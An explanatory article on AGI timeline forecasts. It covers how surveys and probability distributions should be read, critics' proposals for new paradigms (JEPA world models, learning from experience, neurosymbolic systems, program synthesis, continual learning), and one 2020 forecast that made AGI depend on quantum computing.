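# Human-level AI after 2035 by way of a new paradigm: quantum computing and other unproven routes in timeline forecasts

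## What a paradigm shift means in a forecast of human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive work at or above human level. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and much of that disagreement is about how developers will reach it. Some expect them to do so by scaling today's systems, which means giving them more computing power, more data and larger models. Others expect scaling to fall short of human level and think AGI requires something that does not yet exist in usable form, such as a different learning algorithm, a different kind of chip or perhaps a large quantum computer. People who hold this second view often put AGI after 2035. If 2035 does pass without AGI, would the reason be that something basic was missing, and what could supply it?

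Predicting that AGI will arrive late is different from claiming that current methods lack something it needs. AGI could arrive late because money or electricity ran short, even if current methods are sound, and a missing ingredient could be found next year. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. In it, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the researchers must hold both opinions.

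Current AI systems can already do many difficult tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes systems that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Several of these results rest on OpenAI's own reports. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary work, using experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Genewein and colleagues still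 see weaknesses in learning continually after training, handling very long tasks, and planning robustly.

### What counts as human-level AI

The forecast date depends heavily on which milestone the question names. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider only whether the milestone was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

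The survey's forecasts gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date, though the survey cannot show that it adds seven decades. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December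 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap had narrowed to 56 years, which is still very large for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

Even the form of the question affects the forecast. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for each of a set of fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

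The labels add to the confusion. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, at one point attach this older wording to the 69-year gap, although Grace and colleagues never used it. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review; researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

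Among definitions of AGI, the one from Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind sets a fairly low bar, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, sets a high one. It requires AGI to be commercially available and to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If current methods stalled halfway between these two bars, AGI would have arrived early by DeepMind's definition but would still require a breakthrough by the institute's.

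### How to read a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. Its median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Its tail is the probability assigned to late years or to AGI never arriving. Newspapers usually report the median, which leaves out most of the information relevant here.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers a good example. In April and May 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the same experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates carry an "if", so one has to multiply them by the 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the last 20% on no AGI this century.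 The headline year of 2050 is therefore not the year of even odds, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, since it combines medians from two separate questions.)

"Probability after 2035" means all the probability a forecaster has not assigned to 2035 or earlier, including the chance that AGI never comes. For this panel it is above 80%. Even someone who expects AGI soon, with a median of 2032, may easily assign it 40%.

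What this number leaves out is the reason for the delay. To bring the reason in, let B be the proposition that AGI requires a breakthrough that scaling will not bring. Then

P(after 2035) = P(B) × P(after 2035, if B) + P(not B) × P(after 2035, if not B)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives B a 50% chance and expects AGI after 2035 with 70% probability if B is true and 20% if it is false. The overall probability of AGI after 2035 is then 0.35 + 0.10, or 45%. If 2035 passes without AGI, the chance that a breakthrough was necessary becomes 0.35 divided by 0.45, or about 78%.

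Suppose the same forecaster now worries that growth in computing power will slow, and raises the 20% to 60%. The probability of AGI after 2035 rises to 65%, but the probability that a missing breakthrough is behind the delay falls to 54%. A late median alone is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster believes in a paradigm shift.

### The current paradigm and what would replace it

In these debates, a paradigm shift is a change of basic architecture, learning method or hardware. It would replace a fairly definite recipe. Developers start with a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, and pretrain it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human-made data. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal reinforces the model's successful attempts. The model's parameters stay frozen after training. When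 it answers a question, it can use extra computation for intermediate reasoning, look things up and run software tools.

Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. "Scaling the current paradigm" therefore covers more in 2026 than it did when the phrase mostly meant training a bigger model on more text.

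Genewein and colleagues also report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI. Whether this means a breakthrough is needed depends on what counts as one. They define *evolutions* of the paradigm as additions that large research communities are already pursuing on frontier-scale models: nearly unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and training for decisions in interactive environments. They think some of these will be necessary for AGI. *Paradigm shifts* are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. Their examples include networks of spiking neurons on neuromorphic hardware (chips that imitate how nerve cells signal), analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning from the start. They expect such shifts to come mainly in response to hitting a ceiling, and they consider it "near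 impossible" to predict them or their effects.

The line between an evolution and a paradigm shift is blurry. On this account, whether something counts as an evolution depends partly on how many people are working on it, which tells us little about how deep the change goes. State-space models such as Mamba replace the transformer's central attention mechanism, yet they are listed as evolutions. World models (internal representations of how an environment behaves) are listed as both evolutions and paradigm shifts. If continual learning arrived in 2029, a forecaster could describe it equally fairly as a long-awaited breakthrough or as another improvement to the transformer.

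This makes some popular statistics hard to interpret. In a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which TechSpot reported, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The question covered only scaling, so a researcher who expects that adding continual learning will produce AGI within a few years could give the same answer as one who is waiting for a new kind of computer. Another result from the survey comes closer to measuring belief in a real shift. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60% thought human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and symbols.

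A quantum computer would be a shift in hardware. Ordinary computers, including all present AI chips, store information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and measuring it gives one or the other with probabilities that depend on the weights. Describing n qubits generally takes 2^n weights, which is why people hope quantum computers will be enormously powerful, but measuring the qubits returns only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel before measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. Qubits are also fragile, because heat, stray fields and imperfect controls all disturb them. In error correction, engineers spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many error-prone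 physical qubits, and repeatedly check these for signs of disturbance without reading the stored information. Since each logical qubit requires many physical ones, a company's announced number of qubits means little unless it is clear which kind is being counted.

### Three camps

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. *Scaling maximalists* expect more computing power, together with AI's help in research, to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think better algorithms help, but matter little compared with computing power. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

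*Paradigm shift advocates* think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a sound foundation but will not be enough without significant further work. Those who expect targeted innovations to close the gap put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Those who see deeper faults, such as brittleness or a lack of causal understanding, may put it in the 2050s or later. DeepMind's distinction between evolutions and shifts divides this camp, so its members can agree that scaling is insufficient but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Not all of them expect a long wait. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and well-known critic of language models, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". A decade from then is 2034, although he added that the distribution has a long tail.

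*Economic skeptics* mostly forecast when AI will transform the economy, rather than when AGI will arrive. They may accept that AGI-level systems will exist soon, but they expect factories, regulators and organisations to absorb them slowly, delaying the transformation until the 2040s or later. The precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after it was first adopted. A date in the 2040s from an economic skeptic is therefore not evidence that AI research lacks anything.

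Two positions fit badly into this scheme. A person may think the current paradigm can reach AGI without a breakthrough, but still expect AGI after 2035 because the money, chips or electricity for further scaling will come too slowly. Another may think AGI requires a quantum computer. Sarma and colleagues describe paradigm shift advocates as people who believe that the path to AGI runs through deep learning. People waiting for quantum hardware may or may not believe this. Some want the hardware to run learning algorithms much like today's on a far larger scale, while others suspect that no classical computer could do what a mind does.

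## The view that current methods lack something scaling cannot supply

Most people who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect it to come from a new idea rather than new hardware, but they disagree about which idea and how much of the current approach to discard. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would keep nearly all of it and add a way for models to continue learning after training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, would keep neural networks but combine them with software that follows explicit rules. Yann LeCun would stop building language models, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would no longer rely on human text.

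Researchers with more radical proposals do not give much later dates for AGI. Chollet estimates around 2030, Karpathy and LeCun estimate around 2035, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a range of about 2030 to 2045. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is not a critic of the current paradigm, said "five to 10 years" at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so his range overlaps with theirs. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers organisation, notes that many people who dismiss imminent AGI still think it might be only a couple of decades away. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 because deep learning lacks an essential ingredient can cite these researchers' arguments, but the researchers themselves expect it sooner.

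### Why LeCun would abandon language models

LeCun objects to what today's networks learn to predict. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes three limits of language models, one of which concerns prediction. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video. There are too many possible frames, and many of the details that distinguish them, such as the exact movement of each leaf, cannot be predicted from earlier frames.

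Another limit LeCun sees is the lack of a world model, a predictor that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and returns the state that would follow. A system with a world model can simulate actions and choose a sequence that leads to its goal. He says a pure language model does no such search. His last objection is that developers improve a model by training it further on experts' answers, but people can ask endlessly many questions, and a rare one may still get nonsense.

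LeCun also thinks text contains too little information about the world. In the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he compares the data used to train a language model with the data a four-year-old child has taken in through sight. A typical model trains on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which two million optic nerve fibres have each carried about one byte per second, or 1.1 × 10^14 bytes in total.

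The arithmetic is fine, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already condensed. People born blind miss almost all of those bytes and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. LeCun's better evidence is that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without lessons and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He made the same comparison in Seoul in October 2026. IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* reports that he said there that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world.

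LeCun does grant that language models work well for programming and mathematics. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that reasoning in those fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. This is a large concession because most forecasters define AGI in terms of cognitive work, so a machine could qualify without being able to clear a table. For LeCun to be right about AGI, and not only about robots, the lack of a world model must also cause failures in desk work, such as planning a patient's treatment over several months.

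LeCun's claim that language models do not search also needs some qualification. Besides writing out intermediate reasoning, some current systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun accepts that generating and selecting answers is a form of search, but says that such a system is no longer a pure language model. He considers written-out reasoning a very inefficient substitute for simulating the world internally. He may be right, but more computing power can sometimes make up for inefficiency.

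*Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024) reported that LeCun's October 2024 estimate of about a decade to human-level AI depended on pursuing world models. In his Brown slides, he gives no year, saying only that machines will eventually surpass humans. He also rejects the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised.

### How JEPA predicts without drawing a picture

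LeCun's proposed replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years and had essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict pixels. His example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when released, but not in which direction. A network that draws the next frame must either show one direction or blur all of them together. A JEPA predicts only a summary of the next frame, which can include the fall and leave out the direction.

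Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small and unusually clean version, with LeCun as a co-author. It has two neural networks. The encoder turns a camera image o at time t into a list of 192 numbers, z, called an embedding. The predictor takes that list together with an action a, such as a movement of a robot arm, and produces a guess at the next list:

z_t = encoder(o_t)

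ẑ_{t+1} = predictor(z_t, a_t)

The encoder then converts the real next image into its own list, z_{t+1}, and training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared distance between the guess and the real thing:

prediction loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

The method never compares pixels. Because the encoder is also trained, it can reduce the error by dropping whatever the predictor cannot predict.

The encoder could use this freedom to produce the same list for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but its predictions would carry no information about the images. Researchers call this collapse, and avoiding it has been the main difficulty with JEPAs. Maes and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which is small only if the lists for different images spread out in a bell-shaped cloud that looks the same from every side. They measure this by projecting the lists onto 1,024 random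 directions and checking how far the values along each direction depart from a normal distribution. The full loss is the prediction loss plus 0.1 times this penalty. The penalty keeps the lists varied, and the prediction loss favours variation that the predictor can anticipate.

To act, the system also needs a goal, which it receives as a picture and encodes in the same way. It starts with random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to simulate each one, and measures how far the last predicted list is from the goal's list. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. Then it carries out the first few actions, observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

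LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, trains on a single GPU in a few hours, and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival that depends on a large pretrained image encoder. It beat that rival at pushing a block to a target, came slightly behind it at handling a cube in three dimensions, and did worse on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The team also tested whether the model had learned any physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. The method comes from psychologists' studies of infants, who show surprise at impossible events, though the model's environments are far simpler than anything an infant deals with.

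*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment done at Meta while LeCun was there, used real robots. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having a predictor fill in the embeddings of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of footage of a robot arm and records of its movements. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories from which it had seen no footage. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

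The team also tried Cosmos, a video-generation model, as the planner. In one of the two laboratories, Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task, and it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This comparison bears most directly on LeCun's argument because both systems plan by predicting but differ in what they predict. However, they also differ in other ways, and V-JEPA 2's developers were the ones who adapted Cosmos for the test.

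The percentages are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The arm completed the whole pick-and-place task with a box 65% of the time but grasped a box only 25% of the time, which is odd because the full task includes grasping. The researchers also supplied the intermediate steps. They gave the system pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished job, and the system moved from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. Finding such steps is the skill LeCun values most. He often uses the example of a trip to Paris, which a person breaks down into getting to the airport, finding a taxi and going down to the street, without thinking about muscles. Both research teams list planning over long periods as unsolved, so the published JEPAs do not yet show that the approach can supply the ability LeCun finds missing in language models.

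Some outside evidence supports predicting in an abstract space. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes work that probed the internals of video models and found that training them to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, makes their representations useful for action. The survey also notes that one newer variant, which handles uncertain futures, has so far worked only in theory and toy experiments.

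Both systems are built from transformers, and V-JEPA 2 also improves with scale. More video, a bigger encoder, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips together raised its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by four points, to 88.2%. LeCun wants to change what networks predict and how they choose actions, while keeping deep learning. If he is right, companies that already own large computing clusters could probably switch to his method without waiting for new hardware, which is a reason to expect a short delay once the method works.

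### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

Sutton also regards language models as a dead end, but he objects to what they learn from. A language model learns from text what a person would probably write next. It does not learn what would happen if it acted, and it gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that such models imitate people and have no goals of their own in the outside world.

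In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, set out the alternative. They argue that an agent should have one long stream of experience rather than short, separate conversations. It should act on its environment, observe the results, and receive rewards from the environment rather than from a human's judgment of its answer.

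The hard part of reinforcement learning is assigning credit, or working out which earlier moves led to the result. LeCun and Manyika describe this problem in board games, where a player learns only at the end whether a sequence of moves was good. The learner keeps an estimate of how promising each position is and uses the final result to correct its estimates for earlier positions. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, entirely from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, although that version had started from human games.

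Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play millions of games overnight. A treatment plan has none of these advantages, and there is only one patient, whose response may take months. Silver and Sutton suggest using real-world measurements, such as heart rate, exam results or energy consumption, and letting the user's feedback determine which ones count. This is reasonable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results.

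The essay presents AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, as an early example of learning from experience, but the system also learned from human data. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Frontier developers now do something similar when they follow pretraining on human data with reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues mention self-generated data from simulation and the real world as a way around a shortage of good training data, so they treat experience as another source of data for the current paradigm. Sutton is more radical and thinks human text was the wrong place to start. The demonstrations that support starting without human data come mainly from games and other closed environments.

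LeCun and Sutton agree that a machine should learn from the world and be able to predict the results of its actions, but they disagree about how it should learn to choose those actions. Sutton wants to put reinforcement learning at the centre, whereas LeCun, in his Brown slides, recommends abandoning it in favour of planning with a world model and using it only for corrections when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. They cannot both be right about this, so a forecaster who counts both as support for "a missing ingredient" is counting two different claims.

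The essay gives no date for AGI, but in a 2015 talk Sutton estimated a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never come. He made that forecast before the transformer existed, so it can hardly be a judgment of language models.

### Marcus: rules that hold everywhere

Marcus's criticism predates the large networks he is now best known for attacking. In the late 1990s he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the part of the network responsible for the last digit was never trained to output a 1. A person who saw the same examples would guess the rule "copy whatever is there" and apply it to every number. Marcus thinks large networks have the same fault in a less visible form.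 In his view, more data widens the range of familiar inputs, but the networks remain unreliable outside that range because they have not learned the rule.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) disputes the belief that size alone would fix the shortcomings of current models. He notes that the scaling laws described how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension, and that these laws are observed patterns that may not continue. His then-recent examples include Grok 3, which had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor but still could not correctly label the parts of a bicycle. He also doubts that extra computation at answering time would be enough, because developers kept demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they can produce far more data with verified answers than they can for open-ended problems in the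 real world.

The essay is from February 2025, and its examples are now more dated than its reasoning. One model's failure at a task in one month is weak evidence that the method can never do it. The point about verified answers is harder to dismiss, and LeCun makes almost the same exception for code and mathematics. That agreement is fairly recent. LeCun was among those who publicly mocked Marcus when he first wrote, in March 2022, that deep learning was hitting a wall.

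Marcus wants to keep neural networks, and he writes that scaling "may be part of the solution". His 2020 paper *The Next Decade in AI* proposes hybrid systems, called neurosymbolic, in which neural networks work alongside explicit symbols, rules and stored knowledge. A good working example is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024).

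Suppose the system must prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, also has equal angles at B and C. A symbolic engine first applies the rules of geometry to the given facts and derives everything that follows, but this does not yield the proof. A language model then proposes adding the midpoint D of side BC to the drawing. When the engine runs again, it finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the two parts take turns until the engine reaches the conclusion or time runs out. A bad suggestion from the language model can waste time but cannot introduce an error, since every step of the proof comes from a rule.

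AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic engine solved 14 without the neural network, so the combination clearly did better than rules alone. The design works because people had already written down the rules of geometry. Nobody has comparable rules for running a sales team or calming an upset patient, so a neurosymbolic route to AGI would need a way to get them, presumably by having networks learn them. Marcus does not explain how in his 2025 essay, and he gives no year for AGI, saying only that it is increasingly unlikely "in the near term".

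### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

Chollet agrees with Marcus about unfamiliar cases but bases his argument on a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this measure, a chess program that has played millions of games may be far less intelligent than a child who has played fifty, even if the program plays better.

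He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

Chollet proposes program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. For an ARC puzzle, the program might be "find the largest shape, reflect it, and colour it red". Such a program has a great advantage over a trained network because three examples can be enough to find it, and a correct program works on every grid. The drawback is the size of the search, since a programming language with 100 basic operations allows 100^6, or a trillion, six-step programs.

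The neural network uses the examples to estimate which operations are plausible at each step, much as a Go player sees at a glance that most moves are not worth considering. If it narrows the 100 operations to five, the number of six-step programs falls to 5^6, or 15,625, and a computer can test each of them against the examples. (The figures are invented.) Testing protects against the network's bad guesses, although a wrong program that happens to fit all three examples will still pass. If the network leaves out an operation the puzzle requires, the search will never find the answer.

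80,000 Hours names Chollet as one of the researchers who think the current paradigm is "fatally flawed" and needs new ideas that may take time to discover. But in 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had solved most of the original ARC puzzles, he said that his timeline estimate had dropped from about ten years to about five. He also said that such models had some real ability to adapt to new problems, which he had denied of earlier models. In his view, developers had begun to add the missing ingredient by having models search through chains of reasoning before answering. It is therefore unclear whether he is still predicting a paradigm shift or describing one that is under way.

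### Karpathy and Sutskever: models that stop learning

Karpathy's objection, which most users of AI will recognise, is that language models do not keep learning as they work. A new employee learns from corrections and is better at the job after six months, but a language model's parameters are frozen, and pasting notes into its input does not change them. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy compared this with a person who never sleeps, because people seem to use sleep to turn the day's events into lasting memory. He said AGI was about a decade away and named continual learning among the things it still needed. He also expected that in ten years developers would still be training enormous neural networks by much the same procedure, so in his view continual learning would be an addition to current methods.

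Continuing to train the model on whatever it encounters, the obvious solution, can make it lose what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first set of sums while learning the second. A network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same connections. Training on new material changes those connections to reduce the error on that material, and nothing in the calculation protects the old knowledge.

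One current remedy is to confine the changes to a small part of the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large table of learned memory slots, and the model consults only a few of them for any given word. When they taught it new facts, they updated only the slots the model used heavily for those facts and rarely for ordinary text. Its score on questions about older knowledge then fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training and 71% after a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other methods.

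The improvement is striking, but the model was small and the task, learning isolated facts, was narrow. In six months on the job, an employee mostly learns to judge which facts matter, and it is unclear whether that judgement can be stored in a few slots of a table. Still, ordinary research seems to be making measurable progress on continual learning, so a forecaster who thinks it is the only thing missing has little reason to add decades to a forecast.

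Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to acquire an ability. In a November 2025 interview, also with Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He likened current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours, does quite well and will probably have the better career. LeCun's figure of 400,000 years of reading supports a similar point, since no person needs anything close to that to learn to write.

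The two problems make each other worse. If a model needed thousands of examples to learn what a colleague picks up from one remark, letting it learn on the job without forgetting would not help much, because the job does not offer thousands of examples. Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research with very large computers. He expects that in five to twenty years a system will learn as well as a person. He did not say what the new principle would be, and implied that he had ideas he could not discuss. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he wants to add to current methods or replace them, and they have no argument for his approach to assess.

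### The companies that follow these routes

Several of these researchers now run companies, whose funding gives some idea of how much investors will put into an unproven method. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, in Paris. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group, it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Gamble, whose article notes that the investment firm Zetta has a stake in AMI, lists the company's intended uses as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The main published evidence for its method comes from outside the company, as V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work and the LeWorldModel team lists affiliations with universities and a Samsung laboratory.

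AMI is one of many companies building world models, but most of the others do not share LeCun's aversion to generating images. World Labs, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's company, sells a product that turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes, and DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a user can walk through. If world models are the missing ingredient, the version that succeeds may be one that generates images, an approach LeCun advised people to abandon.

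Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, without a product or published research results. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised about $1.1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience. Sutton has worked since 2023 with Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's venture, which had raised $20 million. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started Ndea in January 2025 to pursue program synthesis guided by deep learning.

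The three largest of these sums add up to roughly $5 billion. Marcus estimated in early 2025 that investors had already put about half a trillion dollars into the opposite belief, and Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun dismissed the expectation behind such investment as "complete BS". The ratio of about a hundred to one reflects where investors expect returns, and language models already earn money, so it is weaker evidence of which method will reach AGI. But it does mean that the alternatives have been tested with much less computing power. Their modest results so far are consistent with the ideas being wrong, but also with their being right and nobody having tried them at scale yet.

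It may take some years to tell these apart. FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. LeCun has indicated that AMI may not have a product for about five years.

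## The view that ordinary chips will fall short and only quantum computers could close the gap

Tim Dettmers doubted that even a good new idea could bring human-level AI to ordinary chips. In 2020 he was a PhD student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research, working on large language models. That year he posted an AGI forecast in a shared thread on the forum LessWrong, a rare example of a timeline that depends on quantum computing. He expected AGI in about 2035 to 2037 if quantum computers worked well enough, and never if they didn't.

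### From the limits of chips to a date

Dettmers started from the claim that intelligence is all about computing power. He thought that food energy limits the intelligence of mammals, including humans, and he saw the same dependence on computing power in the rising needs of AI models. He then gave several reasons why classical computers would soon stop improving. Engineers cannot build structures smaller than atoms. A given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and printing finer patterns produces more defects. SRAM, the fast memory on the chip, does not gain speed in proportion to its size. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so beyond some number of chips, adding more to a cluster increases communication time by more than it reduces computing time. He said that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

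He thought these limits left room for about two more orders of magnitude. Another one or two might come from networks that spread better over many chips, such as a mixture of experts, in which each piece of input passes through only a few parts of the network. Together, these gains would amount to a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 over the machines of 2020. He expected computers to hit the physical limits "within a couple of years", while they were still very far short of a brain.

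In a follow-up comment, he explained why engineers could not simply copy the brain. The brain packs its computation into a small volume and runs on about 20 watts, whereas silicon that dense would overheat. Manufacturers can stack only a few layers of memory before too many chips come out faulty. He also thought it implausible that anyone would ever build a brain out of proteins. He arrived at quantum computing by ruling out the alternatives, and offered little positive evidence for it. He admitted that nobody knew what quantum AI algorithms would look like, and that it might be impossible to feed such a machine data fast enough. In that case, he wrote, quantum computers might give us only "excellent natural language processing capabilities", which ordinary chips have since achieved.

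Dettmers used an unusually strict definition of AGI, under which it must not make any "silly" mistakes and must respond as reasonably as a competent human would. He said that if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would roughly agree with another participant, Ethan Perez. Perez did not make AGI depend on quantum computers, and *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers' summary, puts the median of his original forecast at 2046. The looser standard is closer to the one most forecasters use, so even in 2020 Dettmers believed ordinary computers could plausibly reach what many people call AGI.

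The strict standard also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. Silly mistakes, which competent humans also make, are a problem of reliability, and he did not explain why a faster computer would stop making them.

Dettmers's graph at first showed no probability after the peak in 2037. A friend advised him to use "after 2100" for any chance that AGI would never come, and he changed the graph. "After 2100" therefore means "never" in his forecast, and he expected no later breakthrough if quantum computers failed. The organisers' summary groups quantum computing with other paradigm shifts under the dates 2035 to 2060, which obscures the odd shape of his forecast. If he gave quantum computers less than an even chance, his most likely year for AGI was around 2036, but his median was after 2100.

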